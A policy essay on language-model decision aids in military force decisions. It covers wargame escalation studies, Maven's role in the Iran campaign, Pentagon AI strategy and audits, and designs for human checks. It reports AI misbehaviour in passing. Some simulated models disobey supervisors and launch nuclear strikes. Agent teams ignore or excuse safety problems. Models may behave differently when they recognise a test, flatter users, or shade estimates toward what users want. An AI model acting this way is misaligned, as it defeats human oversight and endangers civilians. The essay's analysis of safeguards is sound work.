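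Making the model write about de-escalation before each move reduced escalation the most, while telling it what scholars know about escalation reduced it the least. With the writing step, no country used nuclear weapons, which had happened about six times in the ten unmodified games. The countries still escalated over the two weeks, but their average escalation score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the unmodified games.

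Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, since it tested only one small model in games that began in peace. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so we cannot tell from the results whether the model showed good judgement or a general reluctance to act. A leader who learned that the model always recommended restraint would soon discount its advice.

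A planner who finds the cautious advice unhelpful can also delete the instruction about de-escalation in seconds, whereas only Congress can remove the Chairman's duty to report dissent. Models do not always obey instructions, either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. In simulations, some of the models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

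A less obvious drawback of lowering the temperature is that a model appears confident when it gives the same answer every time. If it gave five different answers to one question, an official could at least see that the software had no firm basis for any of them.

### What the games leave out

In most of these games, the model plays the whole government, and any action it picks is carried out. No ambassador telephones an ally, no lawyer refuses to approve the order, and no cabinet asks what the attack is for. The games therefore show what kinds of recommendations the checks might have to catch, but not how often a government that used such a model would go to war. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might take it as encouragement to do what he already wanted.

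Even the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which does ask models for advice, lets them choose only from a fixed list of options. As the researchers point out, a model could not suggest consulting allies, sending a private signal or getting more information, the things that made delay useful in 1962. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the subjects tested, the alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or versions with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

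Models may also treat a simulated crisis as fiction. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but the countries were named after colours, and those in Payne's study were called Alpha and Beta. A model that recognises a game may escalate because crises in games and thrillers usually do. It may also recognise a safety test and behave more cautiously than it would when advising a real military staff. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, so the results could overstate or understate how much models would escalate in a real crisis.

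Few studies compare models with people, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions. League and Dawson note that human wargames also push players towards action more than real life does, so a high rate of nuclear use by models may partly reflect game design.

In these wargames, a model often acts as referee as well as player. In Rivera's game, GPT-3.5 wrote the account of each day's events, and an overdramatic account could have pushed all eight countries towards escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this kind of escalation among five ways that such wargames fail. He argues that nobody should use them to inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that the use is safe and that others can check. He thinks the games are good for finding faults in a model but cannot certify one.

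### A staff made of copies

A ministry might try to recover the benefits of disagreement by giving the work to several *AI agents*, models that can use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. One would draft the strike plan, and two others would represent the diplomats and the lawyers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied such teams on civilian work, with every agent in a team running on the same Claude model.

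In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to decide how many missed cases to accept. Software built by a single agent caught more cases than software built by a manager and eight programmers. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for the next two, but 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a team's behavior on a task is hard to predict from tests of a single agent or from how a team behaved on a different task.

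The cause was largely *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real patient data, so they often never saw which patients it would miss. When they did see the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. On the sepsis task, these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the basic team. The link was weaker on the news task.

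Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. When the task was writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead who had authority over the team and stood outside the normal chain of delegation had a similar effect on the model with the clearest gap.

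This looks like the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. It also suggests that one reviewer with the power to act is more useful than several who can only comment. For the coastal strike, five agents might each check their own paragraph while none checks whether the whole plan makes sense.

But the remedy only brought the teams back to roughly the standard of a single agent. Rival agencies are meant to catch mistakes that one agency would make alone, and this result does not show that teams of agents do that. A safety lead also needs a standard to enforce. The sepsis teams knew that missing a case was the dangerous error, but in a crisis officials may disagree about whether striking or waiting is more dangerous.

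Copies of one model can catch its random mistakes, much as the independent reviewers in the earlier arithmetic together stop most unsound strikes, but they can't catch a mistake that every copy makes. Jensen and colleagues asked models the same questions repeatedly, and the results suggest that models differ in how random their mistakes are. About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came on questions where its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so other copies could have outvoted many of them. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72% of the crisis questions, so extra copies would mostly have repeated the first.

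Giving the copies different roles does little about this. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate a discussion among team members, the discussion was shallow and implausibly harmonious. Describing the members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. More recent models probably play roles better, but a real State Department official is useful because she can find things out. She objects to the strike because she has telephoned the host government and learned that it will not let the aircraft take off. A copy told to play her has made no such call. It can only write what such an official would plausibly say, and it might invent a refusal that the ally never gave.

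The official also has a duty to object, and her minister expects her to. She can resign, as Elizabeth Wilmshurst did over Iraq, and her resignation does the government some harm. A leader can ignore a copy of an AI model without consequence, and whoever wrote its role can rewrite it before the next meeting. Johnson easily discounted George Ball by calling him a devil's advocate, even though Ball meant what he said.

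## What armed forces have adopted, and which rules apply

Armed forces have so far bought AI mainly for the people who plan strikes, and much less for people like the State Department official who telephones the ally. Their best-documented software finds targets and matches weapons to them, and some of it now also drafts plans. Most of the public evidence is American, because the United States used such an aid on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran and its officials have been eager to discuss the results.

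### Maven and the air campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System, the software behind the Army's twenty-person targeting cell, grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video for people and vehicles. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to Lawfare, special operations troops in Somalia found an early version of the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

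The current version of Maven handles most of the steps between collecting an image and striking a target, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite images and drone video with yellow boxes, which analysts confirm or reject. The system also maps radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. When a user picks a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike in the same program and watch the result. Officers used to transfer this information manually between eight or nine systems.

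Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which lets analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

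CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say only that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison shows how much the software contributed, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range.

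It is also unclear how much of the target list the AI produced. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. Stanley said more vaguely that the campaign "leveraged" Maven, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). It did disclose that use of the language tools peaked at about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) a day. CSIS's figures imply around 80,000 Maven users, so the peak was about 250,000 tokens each, as much as a heavy user of a commercial chatbot might get through. Staffs plainly relied on the tools a great deal, but the figure doesn't show which tasks they used them for.

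Officials say that analysts validate the AI's labels and that officers review each target before anyone issues a strike order. A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself show that reviews were skipped, because planners can select and check targets for weeks before a war starts. Outsiders can't judge the reviews because public accounts of the campaign don't include how long each one took or how many targets the reviewers rejected. The accounts also don't establish how many people did the checking. Tech Brew applied the figure of 20 people to Iran, but it comes from the Army's exercises in 2023 and 2024.

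### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps had never recorded its conversion to civilian use. Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. In his summary, Klare also says the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately, but he treats AI's role in the strike as unclear.

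Human error and a failure of the AI-assisted process could both have contributed to the strike. If a map marks a school as a military building, software that relies on the map will list it as a target, and an officer who checks the target against the same map will approve it. This is the earlier case of several reviewers sharing one judgement. A recent photograph or a source in the town might have exposed the mistake. Speed would make such errors more likely if it left nobody time to look for another source, though no published evidence shows that this happened in Minab. Faster software could also have prevented the strike if people had used it to find and correct old map entries.

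The evidence from Iran concerns targeting and reveals little about the decision to go to war. No account of that decision gives AI a role. There may be an indirect link, since leaders who know their forces can hit a thousand targets on the first day have more reason to think a campaign will succeed. American officials were less prepared for what came after the opening strikes. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war revealed the need for a better way to plan operations over a 90-day period. General Caine's warnings had concerned problems on that longer timescale.

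### From finding targets to writing plans

Software that drafts campaign plans is closer to the decision to use force. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a prototype led by Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft among its partners. It is meant to help staffs at the US commands for Europe and the Pacific draft courses of action, test them in simulations and allocate forces across a whole region. The announcement describes what the Pentagon wanted but not how officers use the software, so there is much less evidence on planning tools than on Maven.

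The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy lists similar projects. "Agent Network" covers AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to destroying it). "Project Grant" is meant to change deterrence, or discouraging an opponent's attack by threatening a response, from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The strategy gives no further detail, but software that suggested when to put more pressure on a rival, and then interpreted the rival's reaction, would be making judgements that can cause inadvertent escalation if they are wrong.

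Ordinary office software may matter as much as either project. Another part of the strategy, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the department's three million civilian and military staff, who could use them to write and condense the papers that leaders read. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, June 2026) reported that fewer than half of the department's employees used AI, and that it was uncertain whether the resulting work was good.

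Maven has also spread to people who review plans. All the combatant commands now use it, as does the Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman in advising the president. Palantir says it gives users a "live, synchronized view" of the battlespace, so in the case of the damaged warship, Central Command and the Joint Staff would be looking at the same map, and an error in it could mislead both. Some NATO allies use Maven too, so an ally whose consent is supposed to be an independent check might be relying on the same map.

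One Maven tool could strengthen that check. American officials need clearance before they show secret evidence to a foreign government, and getting it is notoriously slow. The tool tracks clearance requests and uses a language model to search the disclosure rules. An ally that received the evidence sooner would have more time to question it before deciding whether to lend its airfields.

### Removing friction on purpose

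On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. He argued that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department is to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracts, hiring and data sharing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said the department now treats these barriers as operational risks.

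President Trump extended the approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to buy advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires that the AI be reliable and controllable, and that commanders remain accountable for its lawful use. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

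There is a good case for much of this. Slow approvals leave troops with old models, which tend to make more mistakes than new ones. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staffs once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that reversed those proportions could make planning more careful as well as faster. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. Relying on several suppliers should also give reviewers somewhat more independent advice, although different companies' models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

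Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI it now deploys so quickly. Testers could approve older military AI once because it did one task and stayed the same, whereas language models do many tasks and change constantly. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the wide range still supports Kane and Chaudhry's point that a model needs testing on the task it will perform. They expect hurried evaluation to backfire, because operators will stop trusting a model if nobody has worked out where it fails. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects, and by mid-August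 it had said nothing about their status.

Their criticism of the June memorandum is partly unfair. They say it named no office responsible for making sure that AI is reliable and required agencies to deploy new models within a month. The memorandum asks only for rapid adoption, and the 30-day goal comes from Hegseth's strategy. The memorandum also gave the Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to propose standard testing methods. But the critics are right that it came with no money for the work.

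### Frictions in buying and frictions in fighting

Most of the barriers that Hegseth wants to remove slow the purchase of software, not decisions to use force. A contract that takes two years instead of two months does not restrain a president, and neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum changes who may order a strike, the law on going to war or the Chairman's duty to report dissent. In principle, a government could therefore buy software faster without rushing its decisions to use force.

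Some of the rules for buying software also protect the decisions made with it. A lawyer or diplomat who reviews an AI forecast usually can't test the model and has to rely on someone else's tests. If the Barrier Removal Board waives those tests, the reviewer has less basis for judging the forecast. Replacing the model every few months makes this worse, because officers who have learned where one version goes wrong must start again with the next.

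The strategy also gives staffs a reason to decide faster. Hegseth ordered measures of "operational cycle-time" for the main projects, and said that future funding for AI systems should depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. A planning aid that paused to request a second source would lengthen the cycle and might annoy its users, so a useful check could lower its score. He also wants the department to redesign its procedures as if AI had existed when people first wrote them. The redesign might keep the lawyers' review or treat it as outdated.

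Hegseth's rule on exercises could do more lasting damage. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a funding review. But researchers need staffs without AI for comparison to find out whether AI aids reduce the number of objections or the time leaders spend thinking. If exercises without AI lose their funding, the Pentagon will find it harder to learn whether its new software has weakened a check.

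The strategy also removes most of the check that a supplier can provide. Hegseth required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The administration has a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. But Anthropic's refusal was public, unlike Laird's delays, and the government could turn to other suppliers. By May it had cleared eight for its most secret networks.

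### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether the Pentagon follows its own principles for using AI responsibly. The department had reported 378 uses of AI. Since 2022 it has had a 64-task plan for putting the principles into effect, and 29 of the tasks were unfinished in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

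Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the department's main working group on the subject also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into problems during that time that the group could have helped with. The lapse began more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so the new policy did not cause it, and a department that intends to move carefully may still let such work lapse.

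The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including software for recognising targets and helping with tactical decisions, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to define the working group's role and deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

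The audit also reveals a conflict of interest. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which oversees responsible use, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Five months later Hegseth told the under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board. The same official therefore supervises both the office that is supposed to insist on careful testing and the board that can waive it.

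### Directive 3000.09 and the missing rule for decision aids

The best-known American rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public text dates from 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new weapons that select and engage targets on their own need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before use in the field. Exceptions include some defences against incoming missiles.

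The directive applies only to weapons. A drone that chose its own targets would normally need six senior approvals, while software that advised a president to start a war would need none under this rule. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this gap to the assumption, which they dispute, that such aids leave human judgement intact. They also warn that a model may give users the answers they want, for instance by lowering its estimate of civilian deaths when a high one would hinder the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, but no cases in war are publicly known.

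Even for weapons, the standard of "appropriate" human judgement is loose. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that "appropriate" has no formal definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness by saying that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. It is also unclear whether and how the directive applies to AI agents that plan and carry out a series of actions.

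Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, but no new public version appears to have followed. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive its requirements. Congress has made it harder to do this quietly by including a section on notifying waivers of the directive in the defence act for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). That section covers weapons too. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval alone may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

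### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the one area where governments have made promises about the decision itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the order to the warnings and assessments that reach a president. It doesn't rule out using AI to prepare them, as long as a person stays involved.

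The Biden administration repeated this as a ban in the rules that accompanied its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Trump's memorandum rescinded that document and its "associated guidance", which seems to have removed the ban. The new text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex might. Congress had already made it American policy, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. That wording does not cover how the president is informed.

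The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 is narrower than the American pledge because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently, but they set up no inspections and defined no terms. Either country could comply while using software to decide whether the other had launched a missile at it. The statement still has some value because officials in both countries can cite it when they object to a system that takes the decision to use nuclear weapons away from people.

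### Britain, Israel and China

Britain's defence ministry promised in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI is broader than the American directive on weapons because it covers AI across defence. But Britain also wants speed, and its 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors to weapons. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that AI tools are becoming normal in both office and operational systems, and that armed forces may give up human consideration to gain speed.

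Israel has used AI for targeting longer and more openly than most states. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli military chief of staff as saying one system could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. The Israeli military has said that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The disputed reports about how quickly officers approved Lavender's targets are hard to reconcile with that. As in Iran, the dispute is about how Israel fought, not why it went to war.

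The evidence for China comes mostly from research papers. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model to answer military questions. The South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" that a military college had built for simulated wars. Its makers kept it in the laboratory because party rules reserve command of the armed forces to the leadership. Neither report shows what Chinese staffs use in a crisis.

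Trump's June memorandum asserts that America's competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". But a CSET review of 59 Chinese-language journal articles found that many authors worried about the reliability of military AI and the Chinese military's ability to test it. These worries may not restrain China's leaders, who also want to move fast, but American officials who argue that Beijing will never slow down for safety should at least address them.

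## Ways to build checks into AI aids

American officials who fear losing a race with China would give up little speed by checking only the decisions that a government cannot undo, such as a missile strike. Software can still sort images, match aircraft to targets and draft options at full speed, because a staff can throw away a bad draft. For decisions that cannot be undone, researchers and officials have proposed waiting periods, compulsory counterarguments, separate models for separate agencies, human judgements recorded before the AI's, named sign-off and audit records.

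No published study seems to have tested these designs on people deciding whether to start a war. The experiments involve doctors, shoppers and online volunteers, so they are a better guide to how people in general treat a machine's advice than to how a president would.

### A wait that has to find something out

An AI aid can recreate the delays in military planning through a waiting period. In the crudest version, the software holds each order for a set time before passing it on. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls for decision aids to slow down wherever someone has to make a high-stakes judgement. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) proposes "action rate limiters" to damp a cycle in which two governments' systems keep reacting to each other. The paper doesn't set a rate, but a ministry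 might, for example, let its software propose no more than one escalatory step a day.

The value of a delay depends on what people do during it. Suppose that a strike based on a false premise does 10 units of harm, that four hours of inquiry have a 20% chance of finding information that stops such a strike, and that giving the launchers four more hours to escape does half a unit of harm. Waiting then prevents 2 units of harm on average and adds 0.5. If nobody inquires, waiting prevents almost no harm and still adds 0.5.

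The software should therefore tie the wait to a question. Officials would enter which fact would change the order, who is looking for it and when they expect an answer. The wait could end after twenty minutes if the answer arrived by then. Someone outside the planning staff should choose the question, because planners may pick one they have already answered.

Just telling people to slow down has a poor record. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors used a prompt to reconsider their diagnoses of written cases. The prompt did not significantly reduce their errors. The doctors had no new test results to look at, and a cabinet waiting for a locked button to unlock has no new information either.

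### Arguing against the recommendation

Compulsory counterarguments try to replace the rival agency that looks for the weak assumption in a plan. They are a type of *cognitive forcing function*, a device that keeps people from quickly accepting an answer and makes them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these devices to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. It describes earlier work in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it less often than people who only read an explanation. Users were often most frustrated by the designs that worked best.

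Explanations alone are a weak defence against over-reliance on AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduced it across five studies with 731 people only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Checking a forecast of another government's reaction is seldom that easy. The same review reports that when 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing functions did not reduce the bias they took from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. This result deserves some weight because the task is closer to predicting retaliation than most of the other tasks.

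In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person answered alone, then the group saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and voted. The researchers had trained the prediction model on deliberately incomplete data, so it was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on the kind of defendant missing from its training.

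In some groups a language model, GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate. It challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and it either asked questions at the start or kept arguing throughout. Groups used the AI's advice significantly better when the devil's advocate challenged the AI's prediction and answered people's replies. Challenging the majority view made no significant difference. A planning aid should therefore aim its objections at its own recommendation. But the gain came mainly on cases familiar to the AI, and a new crisis is more like the defendants it had never seen.

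People who argued with the most helpful objector made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A minister who judged such an aid by how the meeting felt would therefore probably stop using it.

An artificial objector may also help people who find it hard to speak up. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested one in 12 groups (48 people in all) whose members had unequal power. A junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Arthur Schlesinger, who kept quiet in the Bay of Pigs meetings, might have found it easier to object if something else had objected first. Another junior member thought the group might as well save the effort if the outcome was going to be the same. The study is small, but both reactions are easy to imagine in a cabinet meeting.

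A persuasive counterargument can also talk someone out of a sound decision. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a language model's counterarguments led people to reverse many of their judgements on moral dilemmas that had no correct answer, mostly when they had felt unsure. A president with good reasons to hesitate over a strike could be swayed in the same way. Counterarguments should come with facts that officials can check, so that eloquence alone doesn't persuade them.

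The model that made a recommendation should not also be the one that objects to it. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants questioned a language model's conclusion, the model produced more statistics in support, then apologies and flattery, but never changed its answer. Using a copy of the model is not much better, since teams of agents running on one model gained little from reviewing each other's work.

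In a crisis, the most useful counterargument is another interpretation of the adversary's actions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recalls King Croesus, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him he would destroy a great empire, and destroyed his own. An aid could keep a plan marked as incomplete until it listed at least two explanations of the hostile act, the evidence that would distinguish them, and how the adversary might interpret the response. Probasco and colleagues also want extra scrutiny of any prediction that does not rest on physical laws, so the aid should display the odds of retaliation in a different style from the fuel calculation.

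This design fails when the second reading becomes formulaic. If every briefing ends by saying that the adversary may be acting from fear, readers will learn to skip that part. One remedy is to require an official to name the reading she finds most plausible after the recommended one, and to explain what would convince her that it is correct.

### Keeping agencies' sources apart

Giving each agency its own model and data is meant to preserve disagreement between agencies. Central Command's software might work from satellite images, the CIA's from intercepted calls and the State Department's from embassy reports. Each agency would finalize its estimate before seeing the others', and software would then list where the estimates differ and which evidence explains each difference.

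Independent AI aids are useful for the same reason as independent reviewers, who stop fewer unsound proposals once they share a judgement. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, giving models separate evidence probably makes them more independent than using a second supplier. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs that Erskine assembled for the Australian government, the lawyer Ashley Deeks suggests that close allies test how their AI systems interact, both as partners and as opponents. Government departments could similarly measure how much their models overlap by running them on past crises and counting the errors they share.

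Even independent systems might weaken a debate if they all agreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a trade-off in taking advice from several AIs, between greater accuracy and greater pressure to conform. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. Showing the sealed human estimates first would at least give dissenters something to point to.

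Software is worse at drawing out what each person knows. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues put 1,475 people into 281 groups of five and divided the relevant facts among the members. Groups with a language model as facilitator shared more of those facts but did not make significantly better choices. In the two studies in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), with 879 people, a model did not significantly increase consensus among groups dividing a charity budget. Consensus isn't the aim in a crisis, but both results suggest that prompting people to talk will not replace officials who have a duty to speak up.

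Separation requires each department to have its own contracts and cleared staff, and the agencies could end up as cut off from one another as Pakistan's were in 1999. Exchanging estimates is therefore as important as the separation.

### Answering before the machine does

Designers can require an official to enter her own figure and a reason for it before the aid shows its figure. This can restore some of the thinking she loses when software drafts for her.

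Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's reduces the damage from bad advice but doesn't prevent it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-ray images alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, people who had already made an estimate moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not this made them more accurate, and the AI's influence was stronger under time stress. If a diplomat put the chance of retaliation at 60% and the aid then showed 20%, a similar shift would take her to 40%. But her original estimate would still be on record, and a colleague could ask what had changed her mind.

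The order of the rest of the briefing matters too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI product summaries swayed shoppers more when they came before other customers' reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. By analogy, leaders should read the embassy's cable before the AI's summary of it.

The aid could also describe a risk without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of mental-health emergencies and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Recommendations from a biased system led them to call the police more often for Black and Muslim men, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the system only flagged a risk of violence. An aid that displayed "launch crews active at two sites" would leave more of the judgement to the reader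 than one that displayed "strike recommended".

A subtler problem is that the official's first answer may no longer be her own. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes people who repeated a biased system's errors after they had stopped using it. Analysts who consult the same aid every day may likewise type in what it would have told them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a plain warning, which is easy to give, reduced this effect. Regular practice without the aid would be another remedy, if the Pentagon keeps paying for exercises that don't use AI.

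### Names on the order

Under named sign-off, the software would not mark an order as reviewed until a specific lawyer and a specific political official had recorded what they examined and concluded. Müller and colleagues want several independent human verifications before any attack that relies on a language model's advice. Jenny Davis, in Erskine's collection, says the people involved should be subject experts, such as senior intelligence officers, not just technicians who know the software.

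A signature proves little about how carefully someone looked. A radiologist would sign a report even if a wrong suggestion had misled them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

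Reviewers also have an incentive to agree with the software. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides it takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while someone who accepts bad advice can blame the software. The form should therefore require a reviewer who agrees to name at least one piece of evidence besides the AI's output. Commanders should also stop using the number of approvals to measure productivity. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that comes from the situation, such as a missile's flight time, from pressure that superiors create by rewarding volume, which is the only kind commanders can end by order.

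Some reviewers will still approve proposals without checking them. Exercises with planted unsound proposals can show how many do. A lawyer who has refused none of two hundred proposals either receives unusually good ones or isn't reading them. But the ministry should not set a quota of refusals, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting proposals over harmless details. It should instead publish how many planted errors each office caught, and give more time or better reviewers to the offices that miss many.

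### Records that people don't avoid

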